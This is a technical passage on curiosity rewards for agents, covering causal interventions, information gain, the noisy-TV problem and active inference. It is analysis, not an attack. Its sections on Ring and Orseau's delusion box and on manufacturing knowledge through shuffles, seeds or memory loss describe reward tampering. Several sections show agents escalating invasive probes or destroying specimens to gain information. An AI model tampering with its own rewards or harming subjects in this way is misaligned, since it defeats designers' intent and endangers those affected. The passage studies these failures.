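The ceiling also depends on what the agent assumes. Ni shows that if the noise in the three-variable example does not follow a bell curve, passive data alone can identify both arrows. The direction is detectable because the effect mixes two noises, so when the agent tries to explain the cause by the effect, the errors still depend on the effect. Passive data from several settings can also help, because a change in outside conditions can act like an intervention. An agent that wrongly assumes bell-curve noise would calculate that more passive data were worthless, and might intervene when observation would have been enough.

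*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) proves a related limit for predicting the effects of interventions. If some situations never occur in ordinary data, and models that fit the data equally well disagree about them, no amount of ordinary data can guarantee a learner's error below a certain floor. The researchers trained image classifiers on 60,000 pictures of digits in which ink colour varied with the size of the digit. The classifiers made no errors on new pictures of the same kind, but their answers differed from the labels based on shape in 26% of cases when the researchers edited a single digit.

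### How many interventions, and how strong?

Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, calculate how many experiments it takes to find a whole causal graph. They assume no hidden common causes, no feedback and enough data in each experiment to establish which variables are independent. An experimenter who can randomise only one variable at a time needs $N-1$ experiments for $N$ variables in the worst case, while one who can randomise any number at once needs only about $\log_2 N + 1$. For 1,000 variables, that is 999 experiments versus 10.

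Broader experiments are therefore far more efficient, but only up to a point. An experiment tests the direction of the link between two variables if it randomises exactly one of them. With eight variables, the number of links each experiment tests is as follows.

| Variables randomised at once | Pairs tested for direction |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7 |
| 2 | 12 |
| 4 | 16 |
| 6 | 12 |
| 8 | 0 |

Randomising a variable cuts it off from its usual causes, so the experiment cannot show what those causes are. An experimenter who randomises all eight variables learns nothing about the links between them. Here an information seeker would prefer to disturb only half of the system.

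Many graphs are much easier than the worst case. *Characterization and Greedy Learning of Interventional Markov Equivalence Classes* (2011) considers variables linked in a chain. Passive data leave one candidate graph for each variable, with that variable as the source from which all the arrows lead away. In the best case, one intervention identifies every arrow. With seven variables and equally likely sources, an experiment on the middle one reveals whether the source is there, to the left or to the right. The expected gain is 1.45 of the 2.81 bits needed to identify the source. If the source is not in the middle, three candidates remain, and a second experiment on the middle one of those identifies the source.

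An intervention can also be mild. Eberhardt and Scheines, in *Interventions and Causal Inference*, distinguish "hard" from "soft" interventions and point out that randomising a variable is not always optimal, possible or ethical. A hard intervention fixes a variable's value and overrides its usual causes, while a soft one shifts the variable but lets those causes keep acting. *Near-Optimal Multi-Perturbation Experimental Design for Causal Structure Learning* (2021) gives the example of a gene knockdown, which reduces a gene's activity without silencing it. It also cites a result that, with unlimited data, soft interventions on several variables one at a time provide the same information as one soft intervention on all of them at once.

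A nudge is enough to find the direction in the yes-or-no example. Suppose the agent can push the first quantity to "yes" in a random 40% of cases, without knowing which ones, while the usual causes decide the rest. Each trial then has an expected gain of 0.041 bits, less than a third of the gain from setting the quantity outright. The total still approaches 1 bit over many trials, so an agent willing to run more of them could learn the direction without the harsher intervention. An agent that maximises the gain of each trial would still choose to set the quantity outright.

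Sometimes an agent needs a hard intervention to answer its question. Suppose an exercise programme leads people to exercise more, exercise improves their health, and a hidden factor such as their constitution affects both exercise and health. The agent wants to know whether the programme also improves health in some other way. Zhou, Elahi and Kocaoglu (2025) present graphs of this form in *Characterization and Learning of Causal Graphs from Hard Interventions*. Encouraging people to exercise, a soft intervention, leaves the hidden factor's influence on exercise in place, so the agent can't use the paper's tests to determine whether the programme has another effect on health. Fixing how much everybody exercises, a hard intervention, removes that influence, and any remaining link between the programme and health must come from another route. Zhou and colleagues find that hard interventions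 are more informative in many cases with hidden variables. Without hidden variables, hard and soft interventions on the same variables narrow down the possible graphs equally.

A stronger intervention can also make an experiment more informative. *Adversarial Causal Intervention Falsification* (Eslami, 2026) studies a procedure that picks the experiment for which the remaining causal models' predictions differ most. Like expected information gain, this criterion favours experiments that separate hypotheses, though the two are not quite the same. In one example, two variables have a correlation of 0.6 and the experimenter sets one of them to a value $a$. If that variable is the cause, the other's average moves to $0.6a$. If it is the effect, the other's average stays at zero. The gap grows with the size of $a$, so without a penalty on interventions the procedure picks the largest size allowed,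 which is 3 or −3 when the limit is 3. A penalty that rises with the square of $a$ can reduce the choice to 1.5.

Eslami warns that the most revealing intervention may be harmful or impossible, and says experimenters must decide which interventions to allow before the optimisation starts. Very strong interventions can also give misleading results, because a system far outside its normal range may behave differently for reasons unrelated to the causal question.

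Other researchers assign a cost to intervening on each variable. In an example from *Cost-Optimal Learning of Causal Graphs* (2017), making people smoke would have a very high cost, and giving them cancer would have an infinite one because nobody can do it. *Experimental Design for Cost-Aware Learning of Causal Graphs* (2018) starts from what passive data have already revealed and looks for the lowest-cost set of interventions that will determine the rest of the causal graph. It proves that this problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows a fast method that always finds the lowest-cost set.

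Even an agent that always chooses the gentlest useful intervention can escalate. Khanzadeh and colleagues use a procedure of this kind, in which an intervention's cost is how far it moves the system from its observed state. At each step, the procedure finds the least disruptive intervention on which at least two of the remaining models disagree, carries it out, and discards the models that predicted wrongly. Results only remove models, so any intervention that separates two remaining models would also have separated them at the previous step. The disturbance per step therefore stays level or rises, until no intervention within a preset limit can separate the models that are left.

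### When one probe can replace another

In the early 1950s the mathematician David Blackwell found a way to compare experiments that does not depend on anyone's starting beliefs or aims. One experiment is at least as informative as another if someone could turn its result into the other's by adding noise or removing detail, without knowing the truth. A dissection that always detects a disease can replace a scan that is right nine times in ten, because reversing one dissection result in ten at random gives the scan's error rate. Similarly, reversing one result in eight at random turns a test that is right nine times in ten into one that is right eight times in ten.

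*The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) restates the main theorem as the equivalence of three conditions for probes $A$ and $B$:

1. Somebody can degrade the results of $A$ into those of $B$.
2. Any strategy that is possible with $B$ is also possible with $A$.
3. Every Bayesian decision-maker does at least as well with $A$ as with $B$, whatever their starting beliefs and whatever is at stake.

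The first condition implies the others because anyone who has $A$ can produce a substitute for $B$ and then act as they would have acted on $B$. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) proves the converse.

The theorem has a direct counterpart for information gain. If $B$ is a degraded version of $A$, then $B$ adds nothing once the agent has $A$, so

$$I(\theta;A)=I(\theta;B)+I(\theta;A\mid B)\;\ge\;I(\theta;B).$$

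In the example of the 16-valued trait, the scan's result contains the two bits in the records and two more. The records therefore can't be more informative than the scan, whatever the agent's starting beliefs. But if the agent only wants to know the two bits in the records, the scan is no more informative than they are.

Many pairs of probes can't be ranked this way. The records reveal two bits and the interview reveals a different one, so neither can replace the other. The records have the larger information gain, but a decision that depends only on the interview's bit requires the interview.

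Blackwell's ranking does not depend on how invasive a measurement is either. A harmless scanner that could read all 4 bits would rank equal to the destructive scan, and one that could also read a fifth relevant bit would rank above it. Better mild instruments increase how much the agent can learn without harsher ones, and can remove its reason to use them.

Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) extend the comparison from single probes to whole policies, or rules for choosing every action, in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* One policy dominates another if, given enough time, somebody could degrade the data it collects into the data the other would have collected. The dominance is strict if the reverse is impossible. They prove that when an agent considers finitely many possible worlds and gives each some initial probability, a strictly dominating policy has a higher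 total expected information gain than the policy it dominates, provided later gains count as much as earlier ones.

A policy that stops after the records and the interview cannot reproduce the scan's result. Continuing to the scan therefore strictly dominates stopping, so an agent that maximises total information gain will continue. The theorem extends this to finite settings in general, where such an agent never chooses a policy if another available policy would collect all the same evidence and more.

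Other rewards for learning can behave differently. In one of their examples, the agent can either learn four bits at once or learn three of them one at a time and never learn the fourth. Information gain favours learning all four. Two rewards that use other measures of how far beliefs move at each step favour learning the three separately when the agent is patient.

### Overlapping evidence

A stronger probe can be more informative than a mild one and still have little to add to it. Evidence often has diminishing returns, which mathematicians express as submodularity. A measure $f$ of the value of a set of observations is submodular if adding an observation $x$ to a small set $A$ helps at least as much as adding it to a larger set $B$ that contains $A$:

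$$f(A\cup\{x\})-f(A)\;\ge\;f(B\cup\{x\})-f(B).$$

*Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2012) proves that information gain has diminishing returns when the observations are independent of each other given the target. Suppose an agent has a yes-or-no question with even odds. Each interview gives the right answer nine times in ten, with independent errors, and a destructive scan always gives the right answer.

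| Interviews so far | Gain from the next interview | Gain from the scan |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.531 bits | 1 bit |
| 1 | 0.211 bits | 0.469 bits |
| 2 | 0.120 bits | 0.258 bits |
| 3 | 0.060 bits | 0.138 bits |

The scan always has the larger gain, but the gains in both columns approach zero. If the agent has reason to hold many interviews first, it will eventually gain almost nothing by scanning.

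The result changes if the interviews share the same errors. Suppose one person in ten is mistaken about the answer and repeats the mistake every time. The first interview still yields 0.531 bits, but further interviews yield nothing, and the scan would still yield 0.469 bits however many interviews the agent holds. So when mild data stop being informative because the agent has averaged out their errors, it has little left to learn from any probe, but a stronger probe can still be valuable if the mild data all share the same errors.

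Overlap can also change which of the stronger probes is best. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) scores possible experiments for a causal question about 5,833 people in a US health survey. Alone, a study that applies the treatment scores 0.50, a study that withholds it scores 0.36, and a cheaper experiment scores 0.44. Adding the cheaper experiment to the first study leaves the score at 0.50, but adding it to the second raises the score to 0.78. An agent that had already run the cheaper experiment would therefore do better to choose the study that withholds the treatment, even though that study scores lower alone.

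Diminishing returns also make planning easier. Krause and Guestrin (2014) note in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* that when returns diminish, an agent that repeatedly picks the best next observation gets at least about 63% of the value of the best possible set of observations of the same size.

### Evidence that only works together

Cheap data can also make an invasive measurement more attractive. Suppose an agent wants to know whether two animals have the same blood type, and there are two equally common types. A record of the first animal's type has an expected gain of zero, because the second animal is as likely to match it as not. A blood test on the second animal also has an expected gain of zero before the agent reads the record, but an expected gain of 1 bit afterward.

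*Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* uses a counterexample with two independent bits to show that information gain is not submodular in general. In the blood-type case, an agent that looks only one step ahead sees no gain from either the record or the blood test alone, so it may do nothing. An agent that plans ahead reads the record because doing so makes the blood test informative. Giving this agent more records would lead it to seek more blood tests.

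Information can also have increasing returns when it matters only through decisions. Krause and Guestrin prove that the value of information is not submodular, because a decision-maker may need several observations before having reason to act differently. If a surgeon would operate only after two positive tests, the first test is worthless unless a second can follow.

### Reasons to keep the specimen

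In the original example, even an agent that plans ahead has no reason to spare the specimen, because the scan reveals everything the agent wants to know. Suppose the agent also wants to learn about the living animal's behaviour, and watching it yields 1 bit a day that the scan cannot provide. If the agent has ten days and can either watch or scan on each, scanning immediately yields 4 bits and ends the study. Watching for nine days and scanning on the tenth yields 13 bits, so the agent keeps the animal alive until the tenth day and then destroys it.

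With no fixed end date, the choice depends on how patient the agent is. Suppose a day's watching yields $g$ bits, the scan yields $s$ bits whenever it takes place, and the agent multiplies gains by $\gamma$ for each day of delay. Waiting one more day is worth $g+\gamma s$, compared with $s$ for scanning now. The agent waits as long as

$$g>(1-\gamma)\,s.$$

If each day counts for 1% less than the one before and the scan is worth 4 bits, the agent scans once the expected gain from another day's observation falls below 0.04 bits. If the agent is learning how often the animal sleeps in the open, with one observation a day, the problem is like learning the bias of a coin, where the gain from the next toss is about $0.72/n$ bits after $n$ tosses. The gain falls below the threshold after 18 observations, and the agent scans. If the agent is instead tracking a quantity that keeps drifting, such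 as the stress level that yielded 0.69 bits per daily reading, the gain stays above the threshold and the agent never scans. A less patient agent, for which each day counts for 20% less than the one before, has a threshold of 0.8 bits and scans immediately in both cases.

Waiting cannot always prevent an agent from losing information. Viteri and colleagues describe a world with two unknown bits in which the agent's first action reads one of them and every later observation is blank, so the agent never learns the other bit. Even a mild first reading can prevent later ones, so this kind of loss does not require invasive measurement.

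An agent also has less reason to preserve a specimen when there are many like it. If a thousand similar animals are available, the agent loses little future information by destroying one, because it can make almost the same observations on the others. It has more reason to preserve a unique specimen, but only as a source of data. Caging an animal may make it easier to observe, so an agent with a strong reason to keep the animal alive can still have no reason to leave it free.

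## Which curiosity rewards fade, and which keep paying?

A reward equal to exact information gain fades as an agent learns about a fixed world, but most curious agents in reinforcement learning use rewards that are easier to compute. These substitutes differ in how much reward they give for an event that the agent understands but still can't predict. Suppose an agent keeps tossing a fair coin without knowing at first that it is fair.

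| Tosses so far | Prediction error (expected surprisal) | Count bonus, $1/\sqrt{n}$ | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 1 bit | 0.1 | about 0.007 bits |
| 10,000 | about 1 bit | 0.01 | about 0.00007 bits |
| 1,000,000 | about 1 bit | 0.001 | about 0.0000007 bits |

Nobody can predict a fair coin toss, so the prediction error never falls. The count bonus fades slowly, and the information gain fades quickly. Over a million tosses, the agent collects about a million bits of prediction error, 2,000 units of count bonus and 9 bits of information gain.

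### Prediction error and the noisy television

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, list four reasons why an agent's prediction error can be large:

1. The model has seen too little similar data.
2. The outcome is random.
3. The model lacks information that it needs, or is too simple.
4. Training has failed to find the best version of the model.

More data can remove epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data, but not aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness. An agent rewarded for prediction error is rewarded for both, and also for defects in its own model.

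This is why an agent can get stuck watching static on a television, which researchers call the noisy-TV problem. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces the problem to 1991, the year of the first prediction-error rewards. OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards* describes a demonstration that put an agent in a maze with a television playing random channels.

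Agents sometimes escape the trap. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) gave agents in a maze a television that changed channel when they took a certain action. This slowed their learning drastically, but in long runs some still learned to collect the maze's task reward consistently.

In the grid world in *Curiosity-Critic*, half of the 900 cells show 200 random pixels, each on or off, which change at every visit. The best possible forecast is one half for every pixel, and its error is always $\sqrt{200}\times 0.5 = 7.07$. An agent rewarded for prediction error can therefore collect about 7.07 per visit to these cells for as long as it runs.

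One fix is to predict only those features of the world that the agent can affect, so that the television no longer produces reward. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* describes how researchers defeated this fix by giving the agent a remote control, so it could affect the television. In *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022), the model instead receives a summary of whatever was unpredictable about an outcome after it occurs, and the agent is rewarded only for the prediction error that remains.

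*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* points out that a poor learning algorithm, a weak model or a partial view of the world can create the same trap even when the world isn't random. To an agent that can't see a player's hand, the player's next card may look random, even if the player follows a strict rule.

### Counts and random networks

After $n$ visits to a situation, a count bonus is typically $1/n$ or $1/\sqrt{n}$. In a large world almost every situation is new, so researchers often use a pseudo-count. They take a model that assigns probabilities to observations and check how much one more sighting of an observation raises its probability. If the probability goes from $\rho$ to $\rho'$, the pseudo-count is

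$$\hat N=\frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}.$$

For example, if seeing an observation once more raises the model's probability for it from 4/14 to 5/15, its pseudo-count is 4. A familiar observation barely changes the model, so its pseudo-count is high and its bonus is low.

Count bonuses fade for anything that repeats, and whether noise repeats depends on what the designer counts. In the grid world of *Curiosity-Critic*, a bonus based on counts of the agent's positions would soon fade because the agent revisits them. But 200 random pixels can form $2^{200}$ pictures, so an agent that counts whole pictures would almost never see the same one twice, and its bonus would stay at the maximum.

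Random network distillation, the method of Burda and colleagues, replaces the count with two neural networks. The first has fixed random weights and turns each observation into a list of numbers. The second trains on the agent's experience to produce the same list. The reward is the second network's error, which tends to be small for observations like those it has trained on. The first network always gives the same list for the same observation, so the second has no random outcome to predict.

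In principle, the second network could learn to copy the first one everywhere, and the reward would vanish even in places the agent had never seen. Burda and colleagues tested for this with images of handwritten digits. They trained the second network mostly on zeros, with a varying number of examples of another digit. Its error on new images of that digit fell as the number of examples rose, so ordinary training had not made it copy the first network equally well on all inputs.

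Rescaling can keep this reward from fading as the errors shrink. Burda and colleagues divide the reward by a running estimate of how much the curiosity returns vary, to keep it on a consistent scale. If every error fell tenfold, the rescaling would gradually bring the reward back up. The agent would still prefer whatever was least familiar to it, however familiar everything had become.

### Disagreement between models

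An ensemble of models can separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, because the models' predictions converge when they are trained on enough of the same data, even if the outcome is noisy. For example, two networks that predict whether a light will come on at random will end up giving it about the same probability.

| Predictions of "on" | Entropy of the average prediction | Average entropy of the two predictions | Disagreement |
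|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 90% and 10% | 1 bit | 0.469 bits | 0.531 bits |

The light is equally hard to predict in both rows. In the first, all the networks model it as random, so the agent has nothing to gain by watching. In the second, each network makes a fairly confident prediction and at least one is wrong, so watching will help show which.

Sukhija, Coros and colleagues (2024), in *MAXINFORL*, use a version for continuous quantities. They score an action by

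$$\sum_j \log\!\left(1+\frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $\sigma_j$ is the spread of the models' predictions for quantity $j$ and $\sigma$ is the size of the noise. The score falls to zero as the models converge. It is an upper bound on the information gain, so an agent can earn more than it learns.

Caron and colleagues compared the rewards in Mountain Car, a standard test in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. They added noise, which in one version was stronger at high speeds and near the bottom of the valley, and collected the data from a car that moved at random. As the ensemble trained, expected information gain fell toward zero in both versions, while prediction error and the entropy of the predictions levelled off well above zero. The uneven noise also raised the entropy, although it gave the agent nothing more to learn.

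They then trained agents that used their models to plan ahead, and gave each one 1,000 steps to get out of the valley.

| Reward | Solved with even noise | Solved with uneven noise |
|---|---|---|
| Expected information gain | 17 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Entropy of the prediction | 10 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

Planning mattered as much as the choice of reward. When the noise was even, agents that received the same information-gain bonus but did not plan with the model made no progress within 1,000 steps. To benefit from the reward, an agent has to predict where it will learn something.

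### Learning progress

An agent measures learning progress by comparing its model before and after an update on the same data. Static stops producing a reward once the model has learned that it is random noise. Burda and colleagues used random networks instead, partly because such comparisons required a lot of computation.

Whether learning progress fades can depend on how the agent describes what it has seen. Viteri and colleagues analyse an ideal learner that keeps its whole history and earns a reward when updating its model shortens the description of that history. In their example, one button reveals an unknown fact about the world and another shows the result of a coin flip. Every later observation repeats the first, so there is nothing more to learn after one press.

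A curiosity reward can continue after the learning has ended. Viteri and colleagues built two slightly different description languages to show this. With one, the learner's best model is always a copy of its entire history, which keeps growing, so every update after the first receives at least one more unit of reward. With the other, the learner receives a reward once and then nothing. Because both languages were built for this purpose, neither result predicts how a practical system would behave.

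The same analysis shows a second weakness: an agent can be rewarded for finding a shorter description of the data without learning about the world. If the language is fixed before anyone decides which button reveals the fact, then in one of the two arrangements the agent can earn the maximum reward by pressing the coin-flip button.

### An alarm that may never ring

Viteri and colleagues ask which rewards lead an agent to the best evidence it could get, assuming that it maximises the reward perfectly. Their main example is a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never rings. At startup the agent makes a permanent choice:

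- *Inspect*: the machine reports whether the alarm will ever ring, and its display then stays off.
- *Play*: the display stays on and answers each button press with a digit and a random colour, by a rule that the agent already knows.

The agent can hear the alarm in both cases.

Inspection provides strictly better evidence than playing. An inspector can reproduce a player's data by copying the alarm record and generating the display's output with coin flips. A player can't reproduce the inspection report, because however long the alarm has been silent, it may still ring later or may never ring. If a player must give an answer that is reliable in every possible world, it can do no better than guess.

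| Reward | Best choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-count bonus, over a fixed run of at least 64 steps | Play | The display produces more varied observations |
| Surprise at the next observation, with any discount | Play | The colours stay random |
| Empowerment (how much actions affect a later observation) | Play | The display responds to the buttons |
| Information gain, with any discount | Inspect | The report is worth a bit at once |

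The count bonus makes the display more attractive on than off, because a switched-off display repeats the same blank. In a run of 100 steps, an agent can earn at most 20.6 units by inspecting, while it earns at least 25.2 if it keeps pressing one of the play buttons. If the agent adds up the bonus over an unlimited future, every policy has an infinite total, so the bonus no longer favours one policy over another.

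Information gain has a subtler problem. Suppose the agent initially assigns probability 1/2 to the alarm never ringing, 1/4 to it ringing at the first opportunity, 1/8 to it ringing at the second, and so on. These beliefs have 2 bits of entropy. Inspection yields 1 bit immediately, and listening afterwards yields another bit on average. An agent that doesn't inspect learns nothing at startup but eventually gains the same 2 bits on average by listening, because either the alarm rings or a long silence makes a later ring very unlikely.

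If each step counts for 10% less than the one before, inspection is worth 1.68 bits and play 1.27 bits, so the agent inspects. If all steps count equally, both are worth 2 bits, and the agent has no reason to prefer inspection. The agent's average uncertainty goes to zero whether it inspects or plays, although if it plays, it can never rule out a late alarm. The earlier theorem about strictly dominating policies doesn't apply here because the alarm has infinitely many possible delays.

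In the alarm example, an agent can wait instead of using a harsh probe. If mild observation will eventually reveal as much on average, an agent that doesn't discount the future gains nothing in total by probing. An agent that discounts the future at all still prefers to probe, because it gets the information sooner.

### Rewards that favour slow learning

In the four-bit example from Viteri and colleagues, some rewards for changes in belief added up to more when the agent learned three bits one at a time than when it learned all four at once. The table gives the total rewards for an agent that starts with 16 equally likely worlds, with all steps weighted equally.

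| Reward | All four at once | Three, one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 4 bits | 3 bits |
| Squared change in probabilities (Brier) | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Change in the square roots of probabilities, squared (Hellinger) | 1.50 | 1.76 |
| Absolute change in probabilities | 1.88 | 3.00 |

When the reward is the total absolute change in the agent's probabilities, ruling out half of a set of equally likely worlds earns 1, because the agent removes a probability of one half from those worlds and adds the same amount to the rest. Every such halving earns 1, however many worlds are left. A single update can never earn more than 2, because at most it removes all the probability from some worlds and adds it to others. An agent that learns everything at once therefore misses most of the reward it could have collected in stages. Information gain has no such cap, and one gain of 4 bits earns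 as much as four gains of 1 bit.

A reward for absolute change would also alter the agent's behavior in the earlier example of records, an interview and a destructive scan. Scanning first gives a reward of 1.88 and leaves nothing to learn. Reading the records first gives 1.5, the interview then adds 1, and the final scan adds another 1, for a total of 3.5. A patient agent would therefore use the mild probes first, which it had no reason to do under information gain, but it would still destroy the specimen at the end.

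Viteri and colleagues also construct a score that rises with every strict improvement in evidence, even when there are infinitely many possible worlds. It measures how well the data from a policy could reproduce the results of other experiments. No algorithm can calculate it for every policy, and simplified versions had mixed results. One had a lower error than the Brier reward in 18 of 22 small planning problems, but an earlier benchmark produced no wins.

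### What trained agents do after the easy novelty is gone

In 2018, Burda and colleagues tested a novelty reward in Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player explores rooms full of traps. They trained some agents on this reward alone, without the game's score. These agents found more than half of the rooms, and one run reached 21. They picked up keys because keys opened doors to unfamiliar rooms. But they had no incentive to repeat an interaction once it became familiar, so their scores did not stay high.

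Agents that were also rewarded for the game's score often settled into playing with dangerous objects once they had collected the points they knew how to get. They jumped back and forth over a moving skull and stepped between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that the novelty reward stayed higher in dangerous situations because these are hard to reach and survive, so the agents had less experience of them than of safe ones.

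This looks like escalation because the remaining novelty lay where mistakes were fatal, but the danger was only to the agents' own characters. The designers let the novelty reward continue to count after a game ended, so an agent that died lost only the time it took to play back to where it had been. Agents trained on novelty alone explored fewer rooms when the count stopped at each death.

More recent evidence comes from Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*. Their method, PRIME, aims to maximise information gain minus a penalty for noise:

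$$U=\text{expected information gain}-\lambda\times\text{expected remaining randomness}.$$

With $\lambda=0.5$, the first toss of a coin that may be fair or two-headed scores $0.311-0.5\times0.5=0.061$ bits. Once the agent knows the coin is fair, another toss scores $-0.5$ bits. The agent therefore learns about a source of noise and then avoids it.

The experiments used two small worlds, each a grid of 10 by 10 cells. In one, an agent can catch butterflies that move at random, and in the other, it can find the single exit of a maze. Only the comparison agent in the last row received a reward for doing either.

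| Reward | Average butterflies caught per episode | Best rate of reaching the exit |
|---|---|---|
| None (random walk) | 2.29 | 0.00 |
| Avoiding surprise | 2.71 | 0.01 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 1.72 | 1.00 |
| Random network distillation | 3.26 | 1.00 |
| PRIME | 3.47 | 0.79 |
| The task itself | 4.11 | 0.93 |

In the maze, the curiosity reward for reaching the exit faded. Late in training, every curious agent that had learned to reach the exit largely stopped going there. PRIME's rate of reaching it fell from 0.79 to 0.04, while the agent with the task reward still reached it every time in 14 of 15 runs. Furutanpey and Dustdar had predicted this, because a familiar exit offers no information.

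PRIME's agents kept pursuing the butterflies for longer, and were still following them closely at the end of training. The method estimates information gain from counts, and its counter treats each number of surviving butterflies as a different situation, so catching one puts the agent in a less familiar one. Furutanpey and Dustdar say that depleting the butterflies was the main source of novelty in this toy world.

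The noise penalty may itself have side effects. Once an agent has learned how an animal moves, the penalty gives it a reason to prefer an animal that keeps still, and the formula does not distinguish a sleeping animal from a sedated one. Furutanpey and Dustdar did not test for such effects.

### Can knowledge be faked?

In a 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, Laurent Orseau argues that knowledge, unlike other rewards, "cannot be faked by manipulating the environment" (*Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*). An agent that plants a message for itself already knows what the message says, so it learns nothing by reading it.

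The argument builds on a 2011 thought experiment by Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. They give four kinds of agent a "delusion box", a device that can rewrite an agent's observations before they reach it.

- A reward-seeker sets the box to report the maximum reward. If it expects an average of 0.5 without the box and the maximum is 1, it starts using the box at the latest when it is two-thirds sure that the box exists.
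- A goal-seeker makes the box show it that the goal has been reached.
- A prediction-seeker makes the box show something easy to predict.
- A knowledge-seeker has no lasting use for the box, because its own program tells it nothing about the world outside and blocks the observations that would.

Ring and Orseau offer arguments here instead of full proofs, and their agents have unlimited computing power. They also assume that the knowledge-seeker's world has no randomness. Orseau acknowledges in the interview that this agent might stare at a detuned television forever. The later knowledge-seeking agent does not have this defect.

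That attraction to noise might have made the agent safer, because a cheap television could occupy it indefinitely. An agent that seeks real information moves on to whatever it has not yet learned once it understands the television. Ring and Orseau praise their knowledge-seeker for being interested in every part of its environment, but this also means that no simple decoy will keep such an agent away from a person or an animal it could still learn about.

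Whether seeking noise does harm depends on the source of the noise. Animals and people are also hard to predict, and an agent rewarded for prediction error has no reason to prefer a television to a butterfly. It could keep disturbing a living subject indefinitely, long after learning everything it could about that subject.

Orseau's argument also depends on what the agent is rewarded for learning. An agent can't tell itself anything new, but it can create new facts. If it shuffles a deck of cards face down and then looks, it learns which of about $8\times10^{67}$ orders came up, a gain of 226 bits. The later knowledge-seeking agent would treat a random shuffle as noise once it understood shuffling, but an agent rewarded for information about the current state of the world could collect 226 bits from every shuffle.

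An agent with limited computing power can also manufacture things to learn. Viteri and colleagues mention an example, credited to Rayhawk, of a learner that sees a long sequence of digits generated by a program from a short secret seed. The digits look random to a learner that can't work out the seed. Once it obtains the seed, it can describe the whole sequence in a few lines, so it receives a large reward for learning progress. An agent could arrange this by having a machine choose a seed, print the digits and reveal the seed afterwards. An ideal reasoner would gain little from seeing the seed, because it would already have worked it out from the digits.

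An agent rewarded for each improvement in its model can also be rewarded twice for learning the same thing, if it loses part of the model from memory and relearns it. Orseau says in the MIRI interview that an agent would generally have difficulty noticing changes to its memory.

Neural networks can also overestimate or underestimate how much remains to be learned. Models that have not finished training may disagree about something the data already settle, and the agent then earns a reward for studying it again. Furutanpey and Dustdar encountered the opposite problem when they considered measuring information gain by the disagreement among networks that estimate future reward. The networks trained on shared targets and became so alike that their disagreement fell to about $10^{-7}$, which was little evidence of how much they had learned about the world. PRIME relies on counts for this reason.

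An agent that only approximates information gain may therefore keep seeking information where there is none, or stop while it still has more to learn. Either error could by chance keep it from using more invasive measurements, but neither is a reliable safeguard because researchers treat both as faults and work to remove them. The better an agent estimates what it has left to learn, the more closely Orseau's argument applies to it.

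## Do preferences restrain curiosity in active inference?

An agent that seeks only information has no reason to avoid harm, except to protect future data. Active inference gives the agent preferences as well as curiosity and combines the two in one quantity, expected free energy. The agent has a model of how hidden states of the world produce what it observes. It revises its beliefs about those states as observations arrive, and it favours plans with low expected free energy. Its preferences are a probability distribution over outcomes, in which preferred outcomes have high probability. Preferences in this form are similar to rewards. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries, 2026) treats the distribution as proportional to an exponentiated reward, so its logarithm is the reward plus a constant.

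### Two ways to write expected free energy

Let $o$ be a future observation, $s$ the hidden state behind it, $\theta$ the parameters of the agent's model, and $p(o\mid C)$ the preferred probability of $o$. The expected free energy of a plan $\pi$ has three terms, which *Planning and navigation as active inference* labels expected value, salience and novelty:

$$G(\pi)=-\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\ln p(o\mid C)]}_{\text{expected value}}-\underbrace{I(s;o\mid\pi)}_{\text{salience}}-\underbrace{I(\theta;o\mid s,\pi)}_{\text{novelty}}.$$

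Salience is the expected information gain about hidden states, such as whether a particular animal is ill today. Novelty is the expected information gain about parameters, such as how often a test detects the illness. The agent minimises $G$, so it seeks both kinds of information along with its preferred outcomes.

Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference and artificial reasoning*, also give the second common form:

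$$G(\pi)=\underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(o\mid\pi)\,\|\,p(o\mid C)\big)}_{\text{risk}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,H[q(o\mid s)]}_{\text{ambiguity}}-\text{novelty}.$$

Here $q$ stands for the agent's predictions. Risk measures how far the predicted outcomes are from the preferred ones. Ambiguity is the uncertainty about the observation that would remain even if the agent knew the hidden state, so it is high when a sensor is noisy.

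Suppose an animal is equally likely to be ill or healthy, a scan is right nine times in ten, and the agent's preferences assign probability 0.8 to a healthy result. The agent already knows the scan's error rate, so novelty is zero. In nats (1 bit is 0.693 nats), the first form gives an expected cost of 0.916 minus a salience of 0.368, which is 0.548. The second gives a risk of 0.223 plus an ambiguity of 0.325, which is also 0.548.

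Risk and information gain both contain the entropy of the predicted observations, so adding them would count that entropy twice. For this reason, *Inferring What to Do (And What Not to)* calls exploration and exploitation "overlapping as opposed to additive imperatives". The first form separates preferences from information gain, so it is easier to see how much of one the agent will give up for the other.

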